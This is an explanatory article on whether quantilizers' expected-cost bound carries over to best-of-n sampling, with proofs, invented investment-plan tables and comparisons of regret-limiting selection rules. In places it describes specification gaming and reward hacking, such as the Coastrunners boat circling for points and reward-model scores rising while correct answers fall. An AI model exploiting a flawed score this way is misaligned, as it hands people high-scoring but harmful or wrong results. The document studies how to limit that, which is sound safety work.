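# Best-of-n selection compared with quantilizers: does the bound on expected cost carry over?

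## What quantilizers and best-of-n do

Quantilization and best-of-n sampling are ways to choose one output from many when the only guide to quality is an imperfect score. A quantilizer ranks everything a trusted source might produce by score and picks at random from the top fraction. Best-of-n draws n outputs from a source, usually a large language model, and returns the one with the highest score. The quantilizer is a theoretical proposal from AI safety research, with a theorem that its expected harm is at most a fixed multiple of the expected harm from sampling the trusted source directly. Best-of-n is an engineering tool that caught on because it is simple and works well. The two procedures are similar enough that the theorem might also cover best-of-n.

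The theorem addresses problems that arise when a score leaves something out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists some well-known cases. A program trained to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners got its highest score by driving in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that researchers evolved to walk reached high speeds by growing large legs and falling over. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the original work on quantilizers, gives an example with higher stakes, in which a program tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A crash doesn't reduce the program's profits, so searching for the most profitable plan does nothing to prevent one.

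The *base distribution* is the distribution over outputs before any selection. For a language model, it is the distribution of the model's first answers. The *score* is the imperfect measure used to rank outputs. The *cost* of an output is the harm that the score does not measure, and it is never negative. The designer wants score minus cost to be high but can see only the score. A harmful output can be so rare under the base distribution that it adds little to the expected cost there, but if it has the top score, a maximizer picks it every time.

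### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, presented the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. A *q-quantilizer*, for some q between 0 and 1, ranks actions by score and samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution. This fraction is a share of probability, not of the number of actions, so a common action takes up more of it than a rare one. At q = 1, the quantilizer samples from the whole base distribution. As q shrinks towards 0, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions that the base distribution could produce.

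Take ten plans for investing a sum of money, with a base distribution that reflects how often human traders choose each one. Scores are expected profits and costs are harms to other people, both in thousands of dollars. (The numbers are invented.)

| Plan | Base probability | Score | Cost | Probability under a 0.1-quantilizer | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread a false rumour and trade on the panic | 1% | 20 | 1,000 | 10% | 10 |
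| Bet on a single merger | 4% | 9 | 0 | 40% | 10 |
| Buy small growth firms | 10% | 8 | 0 | 50% | 5 |
| Buy a technology fund | 10% | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy a broad share index | 15% | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mix shares and bonds | 15% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act on a colleague's improper tip | 15% | 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy company bonds | 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy government bonds | 10% | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold cash | 10% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

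The quantilizer finds the top tenth by counting down from the highest score until the base probabilities add up to 10%. The rumour contributes 1% and the merger 4%. The remaining 5% is half of the growth firms' 10%. The quantilizer then multiplies these probabilities by ten so that they add up to 100%.

The last column gives the *density ratio*, which is how many times more likely an output is after selection than under the base distribution. It is 10 for the two plans that lie entirely inside the slice and 5 for the plan that lies only partly inside it.

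A typical human trader in this example has an expected score of about 4.9 and an expected cost of 13, of which 10 comes from the rare rumour and 3 from the common tip. The 0.1-quantilizer has an expected score of 9.6 and an expected cost of 100. That cost is much higher than the human trader's, but a maximizer would spread the rumour with certainty, at a cost of 1,000.

### Why the expected cost has a ceiling

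Taylor's first theorem is that the expected cost of a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution. In MIRI's examples, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times.

The proof is short, and it rests entirely on the density ratio. Write B(a) for the probability of an action a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. An action above the cut has Q(a) = B(a)/q, because the quantilizer keeps a slice of total probability q and stretches it to 1. An action below the cut has Q(a) = 0. An action on the cut gets less than B(a)/q, or at most exactly that, since only part of its base probability need fall inside the slice. So for every action,

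Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q.

Carey states this as a lemma: no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier. Now multiply both sides by the cost c(a), which keeps the inequality pointing the same way because c(a) is never negative, and add up over all the actions:

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ B(a)·c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's. The argument holds regardless of which actions are costly or why, so the designer does not have to foresee the false rumour or be able to describe it.

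In the example, the bound on the quantilizer's expected cost is 10 × 13 = 130, but its actual expected cost is 100. The difference of 30 comes from the improper tip, which contributes 3 to the expected cost under the base distribution. The theorem multiplies that 3 by ten as well, although the quantilizer never acts on the tip. If the rumour had accounted for all the expected cost under the base distribution, the quantilizer's expected cost would have equalled the bound.

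### Why no other rule does better

Many cautious rules put a ceiling on expected cost, and imitating the base distribution gives the lowest ceiling, so a ceiling alone is a weak reason to choose a quantilizer. Taylor's second theorem adds that no other rule gets a higher expected score for the same worst-case expected cost, if the designer knows only that the cost is non-negative and has a small average under the base distribution.

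To see why, suppose an adversary can place the cost on any action, subject to that small average. The adversary does the most damage by putting all of it on the action whose probability the rule has raised by the largest factor. The worst case for any rule is therefore the average cost under the base times the rule's largest density ratio. If the designer will tolerate a worst case of 1/q times the base's average, no action's density ratio can exceed 1/q. The q-quantilizer gets the highest expected score within that limit, because it raises the best-scoring action to the limit, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to one.

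Some rules that sound cautious fail for the same reason. Carey points out that if a rule gives any probability to an action outside the base distribution, its performance has no lower limit, because the adversary can make that action as bad as they like without changing the base distribution's average. The same problem affects a rule that adds a bonus for human-like behaviour to the score and then takes the single best action. When there is a continuum of possible actions, each has a base probability of zero, so choosing any one of them increases its probability by an unbounded factor.

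The theorem doesn't determine which q to use, because the best choice depends on the base's average cost. If the designer has the same ten plans and scores but knows only that the average cost under the base is at most 0.3, or 300 dollars, imitating the traders guarantees an expected score minus cost of about 4.6. The 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 9.6 − 3 = 6.6, the best of the three options here. Always choosing the top-scoring plan guarantees only 20 − 30 = −10, because its density ratio is 100. If the average cost is 13, as in the table, imitation guarantees about −8 and the 0.1-quantilizer about −120, so the designer would do better to imitate the traders without any selection.

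### What the theorem needs

The proof requires the cost c(a) never to be negative. If the score also leaves out some benefits, c(a) can fall below zero, and the step that multiplies by c(a) no longer works.

For the bound to be useful, the base distribution must also have a low average cost, because the theorem only limits a q-quantilizer's expected cost to 1/q times that average. If the base has a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance. If the base has a one-in-fifty chance, the upper bound on the probability is 2, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1. MIRI stresses that everything depends on how one specifies the base, and adds that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions already tend to turn out very well or very badly.

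Finally, the theorem covers only a single choice. If a system quantilizes again at every step, the density ratios can multiply, and the probability of a harmful sequence may rise by a factor much larger than 1/q. Taylor's paper shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Quantilizers are also difficult to implement in practice, because the definition requires the top fraction of the whole base distribution, and nobody can list and rank everything a language model might write. The wiki entry *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

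### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n independent responses to a prompt from a language model, scores each with a second program, and returns the one with the highest score. The second program is often a *reward model*, which *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines as a function from a prompt and a response to a number, with higher numbers for preferable responses; it may represent human preferences or correctness in mathematics and code. With n = 1, the procedure returns the base model's ordinary answer. Each extra draw takes as much computation as the one before and adds less to the expected score.

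None of this alters the model or requires access to its internals, which matters to companies that can use a model only through its developer's interface. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car manufacturer that wants to adapt another firm's assistant to its own drivers' feedback.

The most direct use of best-of-n is to pick an answer. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026), which is typical of current research, tests four small open models on problems from three mathematics benchmarks, with n running from 1 to 128 in powers of two, and measures how often the selected answer is correct. In *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of a textbook on training models with human feedback, Lambert writes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques to spend extra computation on a question.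 Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes Anthropic on experiments that sample several independent lines of thought and choose among them, with a learned scoring function as one option.

Developers also use best-of-n to make training data. In the method that Lambert calls rejection sampling, they generate many responses, keep the ones that a reward model scores highest, and fine-tune the model on those. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies datasets that pair the best of n responses with either the worst or a random one of the others, which is a common way to produce the comparisons used to train reward models. Selection can therefore affect a model's behaviour even after developers stop drawing n samples. Some developers train a model to reproduce the best-of-n distribution directly, so that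 it generates one response instead of n.

Best-of-n is a standard baseline in research on inference compute, the computation used when a model answers rather than when it is trained. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites several comparisons in which best-of-n matches or beats more elaborate methods at raising the score while staying close to the base model.

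All of these uses depend on the score. Drawing more responses makes it more likely that at least one is good, but *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that this improves the final answer only if the candidates are diverse enough and the selector is reliable. Schweisthal and colleagues show the effect of an unreliable selector. They took 512 responses to each of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, from three different models, and had a reward model choose. As n grew, the score of the chosen response kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell, which is a milder form of the failure seen in the boat that went in circles.

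### From n to 1/q

Best-of-n always takes the top draw, which makes it sound like a maximizer. But the draws are random, so the output is random too, and one can work out its distribution exactly. Define the *rank* of an output as the share of the base distribution that it outscores, from 0 to 1. In the table, the growth firms have a rank of 0.85 and the rumour a rank of 0.99. Suppose that no two outputs have the same score. All n draws score no higher than a given output with probability (rank + base probability)ⁿ. All n score strictly lower with probability rankⁿ. The difference between these is the probability that the output is the winner, as Beirami and colleagues prove:

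probability under best-of-n = (rank + base probability)ⁿ − rankⁿ.

Dividing an output's probability under best-of-n by its base probability gives the density ratio, on which the quantilizer's guarantee depends. This ratio depends on the order of the scores but not on their size.

For the rumour with n = 10, the formula gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, compared with 10% for the 0.1-quantilizer. The same calculation for all ten plans gives the following comparison.

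| Rule | Expected score | Expected cost | Cost as a multiple of the base's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 4.9 | 13 | 1 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 9.6 | 100 | 7.7 |
| Best-of-10 | 9.2 | 96 | 7.4 |
| Maximizer | 20 | 1,000 | 77 |

In this example, best-of-10 is close to the 0.1-quantilizer and far from the maximizer. But the quantilizer excludes every plan below a cutoff, while best-of-10 favours higher ranks gradually, and about one time in five it returns a plan that the quantilizer would never choose. The example uses ten invented plans, only one of them a disaster, so it doesn't show whether n can also stand in for 1/q for a language model with a flawed reward model.

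## The view that best-of-n is a workable quantilizer

Two people who asked how one would build a quantilizer from a language model both ended up at best-of-n. Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, begins with the base distribution, which nobody knows how to write down explicitly. His substitute is to train a model on human text and prompt it to describe how a good person would go about the task. The model's answers to that prompt then serve as the base. To quantilize, he draws 1/q answers and returns the one at the top. With q = 0.01 that means a hundred draws, or best-of-100 under another name. (Jermyn himself doubts that this would do much for safety, partly because of what such a base might contain.)

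In a 2023 comment on an introduction to quantilizers, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan described a procedure that is closer to a true quantilizer. You sample from a model that you think is safe to estimate the score at a chosen percentile, then keep drawing until an output beats that score. Statisticians call this rejection sampling, which differs from the training method that Lambert calls by the same name. Chan adds that it is simpler and "almost as good" to draw N outputs and take the best.

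### How close the two procedures are

Suppose q = 0.01. The rejection sampler needs a hundred draws on average to get one in the top 1%, so it takes about as much compute as best-of-100. With probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, none of the first hundred draws reaches the top 1%. The rejection sampler then keeps drawing, while best-of-100 returns the best of the hundred.

Best-of-100 still ranks only slightly lower on average than the quantilizer. The quantilizer's output is equally likely to fall anywhere between ranks 0.99 and 1, so its average rank is 0.995, while the average for best-of-100 is 100/101, or about 0.990. Average rank is also the win rate, the chance of outscoring a fresh draw from the base. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n's win rate is at most n/(n + 1) for any model.

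There is a closer connection, through the second-best of the hundred draws. The winner differs from an ordinary draw only in having outscored this runner-up, so once the runner-up's score is known, the winner is a random draw from everything in the base that scores higher. That is a quantilizer with its cutoff at the runner-up's score. Best-of-n is therefore rejection sampling with a threshold that varies from batch to batch. For n = 100, about 2% of the base lies above the threshold on average, and in some batches far less.

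Averaged over batches, best-of-n has the same ceiling as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, even with the thin slices included. A slice of size q multiplies the probability of everything in it by 1/q. The runner-up has rank t with density n(n − 1)·tⁿ⁻²·(1 − t), and the slice above it has size 1 − t, so its multiplier is 1/(1 − t). Multiplying the density by 1/(1 − t) and integrating from 0 to 1 gives an average multiplier of exactly n.

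A threshold fixed in advance also has to be accurate, but the score that marks the top 1% differs from prompt to prompt, and a designer can only estimate it. If the estimated score marks the top 0.1% instead, the result is a 0.001-quantilizer, and the ceiling is 1,000 rather than 100. With best-of-n, the designer sets the ceiling by choosing the number of draws.

Best-of-n gives up the optimality in Taylor's second theorem, which Chan's comment singles out as the important part of the work. Chan adds that best-of-n meets other optimality criteria. For example, *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-n has essentially the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL divergence from the base (the average log density ratio, a common measure of distance).

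Another argument for this view comes from Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They point out that no way of choosing from a fixed batch gets a higher score than taking the highest-scoring output. They also prove that, with n well tuned, no method that only draws and scores samples can guarantee a much better win rate than best-of-n. Finally, they study a direct approximation to the quantilizer that draws N outputs and returns a random one of the N/M that score highest. If N is no larger than M, only one output qualifies, so the approximation is the same as best-of-n.

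### Adding up the costs

None of this depends on the details of the ranking as much as it might seem, because best-of-n's ceiling has a proof that never mentions ranks. Call the candidates X₁ to Xₙ and let X* be the one that the procedure returns. Then

c(X*) ≤ c(X₁) + c(X₂) + … + c(Xₙ),

because c(X*) is one of the terms on the right and none of the others is negative. Now take the average of both sides. Each candidate comes from the base distribution, so each term on the right averages to the base's expected cost, and there are n of them:

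expected cost of best-of-n ≤ n × expected cost of the base.

This argument doesn't use the score, so the ceiling holds whether the reward model is accurate or useless. It also holds when a human judge compares all the candidates side by side, or when an adversary who knows every cost always returns the most harmful candidate in the batch.

In the example of the ten investment plans, suppose an adversary chooses from ten draws. It returns the false rumour whenever that is drawn, which happens 9.6% of the time. In another 73% of cases, the improper tip is drawn without the rumour, and the adversary returns the tip. The expected cost is 0.096 × 1,000 + 0.73 × 20, or about 110, against a ceiling of 130. Ordinary best-of-10, with expected profit as the score, already has an expected cost of 96, so the adversary gains surprisingly little from knowing the costs. It falls short of the ceiling because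 some batches contain more than one harmful candidate, and it can return only one.

The draws don't have to be independent either, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the terms are related. Each candidate, taken alone, only has to follow the base distribution. Suppose someone writes the ten plans on a hundred cards in proportion to their base probabilities, with the rumour on one card, and then deals ten cards. The draws are related, because the rumour can't be dealt twice. But each card still has a 1% chance of being the rumour, and exactly 10% of hands contain it. This makes the rumour ten times likelier, which is the full factor the bound allows and slightly more than independent draws produce. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) computes its best-of-n results this way, by drawing without replacement from stored pools of responses.

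The number of draws can vary too. If the draws are independent and the decision to stop depends only on what has come up so far, the expected total cost is the expected number of draws times the base's expected cost, a standard result called Wald's identity. Chan's rejection sampler makes 1/q draws on average, so adding up the costs shows that its expected cost is at most 1/q times the base's. This is another way to derive Taylor's first theorem. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes Best-of-Poisson, a version of best-of-n in which the number of draws is one plus a random Poisson number with average μ. The paper's formula for its distribution implies that the largest density ratio is μ + 1, which is again the average number of draws.

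### When candidates stop following the base

The one requirement on the candidates is easy to break in practice. Suppose a developer asks for ten different plans to get a good spread of options. The example has only ten plans, so every list contains the rumour, which is always selected because it has the top score. The expected cost is then 1,000, against a supposed ceiling of 130. A language model can produce far more than ten answers, but the same kind of problem arises. If the developer includes the model's earlier answers in the prompt and asks for something different, later candidates are more likely to be answers that the model would otherwise rarely give.

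Revision is worse because the score shapes the distribution from which later candidates are drawn. The system shows the model the best answer so far and asks for one that would score higher. After enough rounds, the search can reach outputs that n separate draws from the base would almost never contain, so the number of rounds no longer bounds the expected cost.

In both cases the first inequality still holds, because the winner's cost is at most the sum of all the candidates' costs. Only the last step, which replaces each candidate's expected cost with the base's, fails. A developer who knows something about the altered distributions can therefore still get a bound. With sixty draws from one prompt and forty from another, the winner's expected cost is at most sixty times the first prompt's expected cost plus forty times the second's. Jermyn considers a change of this sort when he suggests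 asking for a person who is "extremely capable" as well as good. The new prompt defines a new base, which may be more dangerous than the old one, and the bound becomes n times the new base's expected cost. For revised answers, though, it is hard to see how anyone would know the expected cost of the later rounds.

### Where the winner ranks

Adding up the costs gives a bound on the total harm, but working out which outputs become more likely requires the distribution of the selected output's rank.

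A single draw from the base has a rank that is uniform between 0 and 1, as long as no one output takes up a noticeable share of the probability. Khalaf and colleagues state this as an assumption and argue that it costs little generality, because one can always sort the outputs by score and work with positions in the ordering. The winner of n independent draws ranks no higher than u with probability uⁿ, and the density of its rank is the slope of that curve:

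n·uⁿ⁻¹.

The base has density 1 at every rank, so this expression is also the density ratio. It increases with u and reaches its maximum, n, at the top rank. When single outputs have noticeable probability, the exact formula of Beirami and colleagues gives the same upper bound, because the slope of uⁿ is at most n between 0 and 1. The bound can then be very loose. In their example of a model with two equally likely outputs, best-of-n picks the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the density ratio stays below 2 however large n is.

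The next table compares the density ratios of the two procedures at several ranks.

| Rank | Best-of-100 | 0.01-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 13.5 | 0 |
| 0.995 | 61 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

Within the top 1% of outputs, best-of-100 raises the probability of each output by less than the 0.01-quantilizer does, except at rank 1, where the two are equal. The quantilizer picks at random from that top 1%, which makes every output there a hundred times likelier. Best-of-100 puts some of that probability on outputs slightly lower down, with ranks from about 0.955 to 0.99.

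Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of n samples, and most of what the model could say isn't among them. Half the time, the winner of best-of-100 has a rank below 0.993, so at least 0.7% of the base distribution would have scored higher. A maximizer that searched everything the model could write would return rank 1 every time.

Gui, Shao and colleagues prove a precise version of this limit. If a flaw in the score affects only the top fraction δ of the ranking, it can change the expected quality of best-of-n's output by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the full range of quality. This is never more than nδ times that range, so the flaw has little effect until n is around 1/δ. They mean this mainly as a warning to developers, since a reward model can pass its tests at small n and fail at large n, and with 64 draws nearly half of all winners come from the top 1%. But the same math also limits how far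 into the top of the ranking a given number of draws is likely to reach. Jermyn counts that limit as a weakness, because the extra optimization is small for the number of draws it takes. Doubling n only halves the top fraction of the base distribution from which the winner typically comes, and a hundred draws amount to fewer than seven doublings.

The bound on the density ratio limits mistakes in the score as well as harm. Sriraman and Block measure how often a reward model and the true preference disagree about which of two ordinary responses is better. They show that this rate is at most n times as high when one of the two responses is the winner of best-of-n. A reward model that is wrong about one ordinary pair in a thousand is therefore wrong about at most one in ten when n is 100. If it is wrong about one ordinary pair in twenty, which would still be good for a reward model, the bound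 guarantees nothing once n reaches 20, because it then allows an error rate of 100%.

### Harm at the very top of the ranking

The worst case is when harmful outputs rank at the top, where both procedures raise probabilities the most. Let p be the total base probability of a harmful set that outscores everything else. Best-of-n avoids the set only if all n draws miss it, so it returns a harmful output with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The quantilizer returns one with probability p/q, or with certainty if p is at least q.

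| Base probability of the harmful set | Best-of-100 | 0.01-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00995 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.634 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.994 | 1 |

For rare harms, the two are practically the same. When p is 0.0001, a batch of 100 almost never contains two harmful outputs, so the chance that it contains one is very nearly 100p. At p = 0.01, the harmful outputs fill the top 1% from which the quantilizer samples, so it always picks one. Best-of-100 avoids them 37% of the time, but only because no draw in those batches reached the top 1%. I wouldn't call that a safety feature, and by p = 0.05 the chance of avoiding a harmful output is close to zero.

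If the harmful outputs are the top fraction p of the ranking, best-of-n returns one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. By Bernoulli's inequality this is at most np, so best-of-n does no worse here than a quantilizer with q = 1/n. It does worse when the harm lies just below the quantilizer's cutoff. If the harmful outputs occupy ranks 0.98 to 0.99, the 0.01-quantilizer never returns one, while best-of-100 does so 23% of the time. That is 23 times the base rate of 1%, still well below the limit of 100 times. Wherever the harm sits in the ranking, n draws from the base make it at most n times as likely, so taking the maximum does not by itself void the bound.

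## The view that a random pick from the top is safer than the best pick

Best-of-n's ceiling is n times the base's expected cost, so it rises when developers increase n to get better answers. Extra draws make the batch more likely to contain something good, but they also make the selection harsher, because the winner has to outscore more candidates. A developer can't have the first effect without the second, because n controls both. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) calls these the "dual, but opposing, roles" of n. A quantilizer has a separate setting for each. The fraction q fixes how strongly the procedure favours high scores, and the number of draws affects only how accurately it locates the top fraction.

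In the example of the ten investment plans, best-of-n had an expected cost of 96, close to the 0.1-quantilizer's 100. With a hundred draws, best-of-n spreads the false rumour 63% of the time, and its expected cost rises to 634. If the developer instead picks at random from the ten highest-scoring of the hundred draws, the expected cost is 100, because on average the rumour comes up once in a hundred draws and fills one of the ten places. With a thousand draws, best-of-n is almost certain to spread the rumour, while a random pick from the top hundred still does so one time in ten.

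The random pick has a much lower expected profit, about 9.6 against 16 for best-of-100. All of that difference comes from the rumour.

### How extra draws can make the answer worse

Huang and colleagues study the *regret* of best-of-n, which is how far the expected true value of its output falls short of some better distribution that one would like to match, such as an expert's answers. They assume that the score is roughly right about ordinary outputs. Write ε² for its mean squared error under the base distribution, and suppose that true values and scores both lie between 0 and R. Write C for the better distribution's average density ratio relative to the base, averaged over the better distribution's own outputs. C is large when the base rarely produces the outputs one wants. For n above a certain size, and up to a constant factor, regret is at most

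R · C · log(R/ε²) / n + √(n · ε²).

The first term falls as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an answer as good as the expert's. But the second term rises, because the winner is more likely to be an answer whose score is too high.

The winner's expected error is the average, over the base distribution, of each output's density ratio times its error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the product of the mean squared density ratio and the mean squared error. Best-of-n's density ratio averages 1 and never exceeds n, so its mean square is at most n, which puts the square root of n in the bound.

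The following numbers use R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and ignore the logarithm and the constants.

| Draws | Loss from too small a search | Loss from errors in the score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

True value can't fall by more than 1 here, so the bound guarantees nothing at either ten draws or ten thousand.

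An upper bound that rises with n doesn't prove that performance falls, because the bound may be loose. Huang and colleagues therefore prove a matching lower bound. For any n above a small constant, there is a combination of base model, score and true value for which best-of-n's regret is at least about √(n · ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors, even though the base model produces good answers often enough. Suppose that one output in ten thousand is worthless but gets the top score, and that the score is exactly right about everything else. The mean squared error is then 0.0001, as in the table. Best-of-100 returns a worthless output 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 does so 63% of the time. The score's average accuracy is the same in both cases, and it would look excellent in any test on ordinary outputs.

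This is a worst case, and many scores will do better. But a developer can't easily tell which case applies, and Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know where the decline begins for a particular prompt. They also prove that, in the worst case, even the best n leaves a regret of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves order ε. If ε is 0.001, that is roughly 0.01 against 0.001.

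There is an exception when no output is more than a fixed number of times likelier under the better distribution than under the base. A well-chosen n then brings best-of-n's regret down to order ε, apart from a logarithm. This covers tasks in which every answer is either right or wrong, because the better distribution can be the base restricted to its correct answers. If a tenth of the base's answers are correct, this restriction makes each of them ten times likelier. The second term of the bound remains, so too large an n can still do harm.

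*Best-of-Majority* (2025) formally defines the property that best-of-n lacks, scaling-monotonicity. Roughly, a method has this property if more draws never worsen its guarantee and if, with an accurate score, enough draws make regret arbitrarily small. The paper constructs problems on which best-of-n's regret stays above a constant even as the number of draws goes to infinity.

### Separating the search from the pressure

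Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, that has one setting for the number of draws and another, β, for caution. It aims at a fixed target distribution, in which an output's density ratio is

(score − λ) / β if the score is above λ, and 0 otherwise.

The cutoff λ is the value that makes the probabilities add up to one. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.0002, then λ is 0.98. The density ratio rises linearly from 0 at a score of 0.98 to 50 at 0.99 and 100 at 1. A 0.01-quantilizer would make everything above 0.99 100 times as likely and exclude everything else.

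To sample from this target, the method first draws a batch and uses its scores to estimate λ. It then goes through a second batch one output at a time and accepts each with probability proportional to its target density ratio. It returns the first output it accepts, or one more ordinary draw if it accepts none.

The target is the distribution with the highest expected score after subtracting a penalty, which is β times the χ²-divergence from the base. This divergence is half the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1, so large density ratios are especially expensive. Once the number of draws is somewhat above R/β, the regret is at most, up to a constant factor,

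√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β.

This expression doesn't depend on the number of draws. The best β makes its three terms equal, at about 0.03 each when C = 10 and ε = 0.01. Their sum is about 0.09, which is about half the minimum sum of best-of-n's two terms (0.19, at about 160 draws), though both figures leave out constants. Developers usually can't choose β this way because they don't know C and ε. But once they have settled on a β, they can use as much computation as they have available without weakening the guarantee.

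The term "scaling-monotonic" slightly overstates this property. Huang and colleagues note that performance may still decline with more draws if it starts above the bound, but it can't fall below the bound. In their experiments on grade-school mathematics, the method maintained its accuracy at batch sizes where best-of-n had become less accurate.

Although the paper is about regret, its method also bounds expected cost. The density ratio of the target to the base never exceeds 1 + R/β, so by Taylor's argument the target's expected cost is at most 1 + R/β times the base's. By Taylor's second theorem, a quantilizer with the same maximum density ratio would have an expected score at least as high.

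Other methods separate the two roles in different ways. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) defines its target distribution in advance and uses extra computation to approximate it more closely. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) studies a randomized variant of best-of-n and assumes that the score's errors follow a bell curve under the base. As n grows, the average error in the selected response's score rises without limit under best-of-n but settles at a finite value under the randomized variant. In exchange, the variant's win rate stops short of 100%.

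### A quantilizer under another name

Block, who co-wrote the paper on InferenceTimePessimism, proposed a simpler rule with Sriraman in 2026. They object to measuring a score by its squared error, because multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which output best-of-n returns. Reward models also usually learn from people's choices between pairs of responses, so there may be no true numerical value for the score to match. They therefore measure success by win rate, and the score by its error rate on ordinary pairs.

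The new rule comes from a different penalty. Fix a number M. For each output, take the amount, if any, by which its new probability exceeds M times its base probability, and add these amounts up. The total is the *excess*. Sriraman and Block look for the distribution that maximizes

expected score − R × excess.

Making an output up to M times likelier incurs no penalty, and going further never increases the expected score minus the penalty. If a distribution has excess probability above that limit, moving it to outputs still below the limit loses at most R in score per unit of probability moved, because scores lie between 0 and R, and reduces the penalty by R per unit. So at least one of the best distributions has no excess, and the problem becomes getting the highest expected score without making any output more than M times likelier, which Taylor's second theorem solves.

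The solution is the base distribution restricted to outputs that score above the (1 − 1/M) quantile, which is a q-quantilizer with q = 1/M. *When to use quantilization* points out that varying the limit gives all the best trade-offs between the score and the guarantee on harm. Sriraman and Block don't cite Taylor, and they call their rule a regularized form of best-of-n. They started from a reward model's mistakes about which response people prefer, whereas Taylor started from harms that nobody could specify.

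If the penalty per unit of excess were much smaller than R, it could be worth making a very high-scoring output more than M times likelier, and the solution could be more complicated than a quantilizer.

### Choosing at random from a shortlist

Sriraman and Block approximate the rule with a batch of draws. The steps are:

1. Draw N outputs from the base model and score them, breaking ties at random.
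2. Keep the k highest-scoring outputs, where k is N/M rounded up.
3. Return one of the k at random, each with equal probability.

With M = 100 and 10,000 draws, for example, the procedure picks one of the best hundred. This is a finite-sample quantilizer. Chan had already mentioned the idea in brackets in the 2023 comments on *Explained simply quantilizers*. Another commenter there wrote that it approximates a quantilizer with good guarantees but couldn't remember how good they were.

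Its ceiling on cost has a proof as short as the one for best-of-n. Call the candidates X₁ to X_N and the returned output X*. Given the batch, X* is equally likely to be any of the k shortlisted candidates, so its expected cost is the sum of their costs divided by k. Costs are never negative, so adding the costs of the candidates that missed the shortlist can only increase that sum:

expected cost of X*, given the batch ≤ (c(X₁) + … + c(X_N)) / k.

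Now average over batches. Each of the N terms on the right averages to the base's expected cost, so

expected cost of X* ≤ (N/k) × expected cost of the base ≤ M × expected cost of the base.

The last step holds because k is at least N/M. Sriraman and Block use the same argument to bound the density ratio. They count the candidates that fall in a given set of outputs instead of adding up costs, and conclude that no set becomes more than M times as likely, whatever N is.

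As with best-of-n, the proof does not depend on how the candidates are scored. Even if an adversary filled the shortlist with the most harmful candidates in the batch, the ceiling would still be M. The proof does require the final choice from the shortlist to be random. If a person or a second reward model picks a favourite instead, dividing by k is no longer valid, and the ceiling goes back up to N.

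Suppose a harmful set has a base probability of 0.0001 and outscores everything else. As the number of draws grows, the shortlist remains the top 1% of the draws, so M = 100 throughout.

| Draws | Chance of harm, best-of-N | Chance of harm, random pick from shortlist | Win rate, best-of-N | Win rate, random pick from shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 99.01% | 99.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 99.90% | 99.45% |
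| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 99.99% | 99.50% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 1.0% | 99.999% | 99.50% |

The win rates are measured with the score itself, and those for the random pick come from an exact formula in the paper, 1 − (k + 1)/(2(N + 1)). In the first row, the two procedures are the same. By the last row, best-of-N is practically a maximizer, while the random pick is as risky as it was with a hundred draws.

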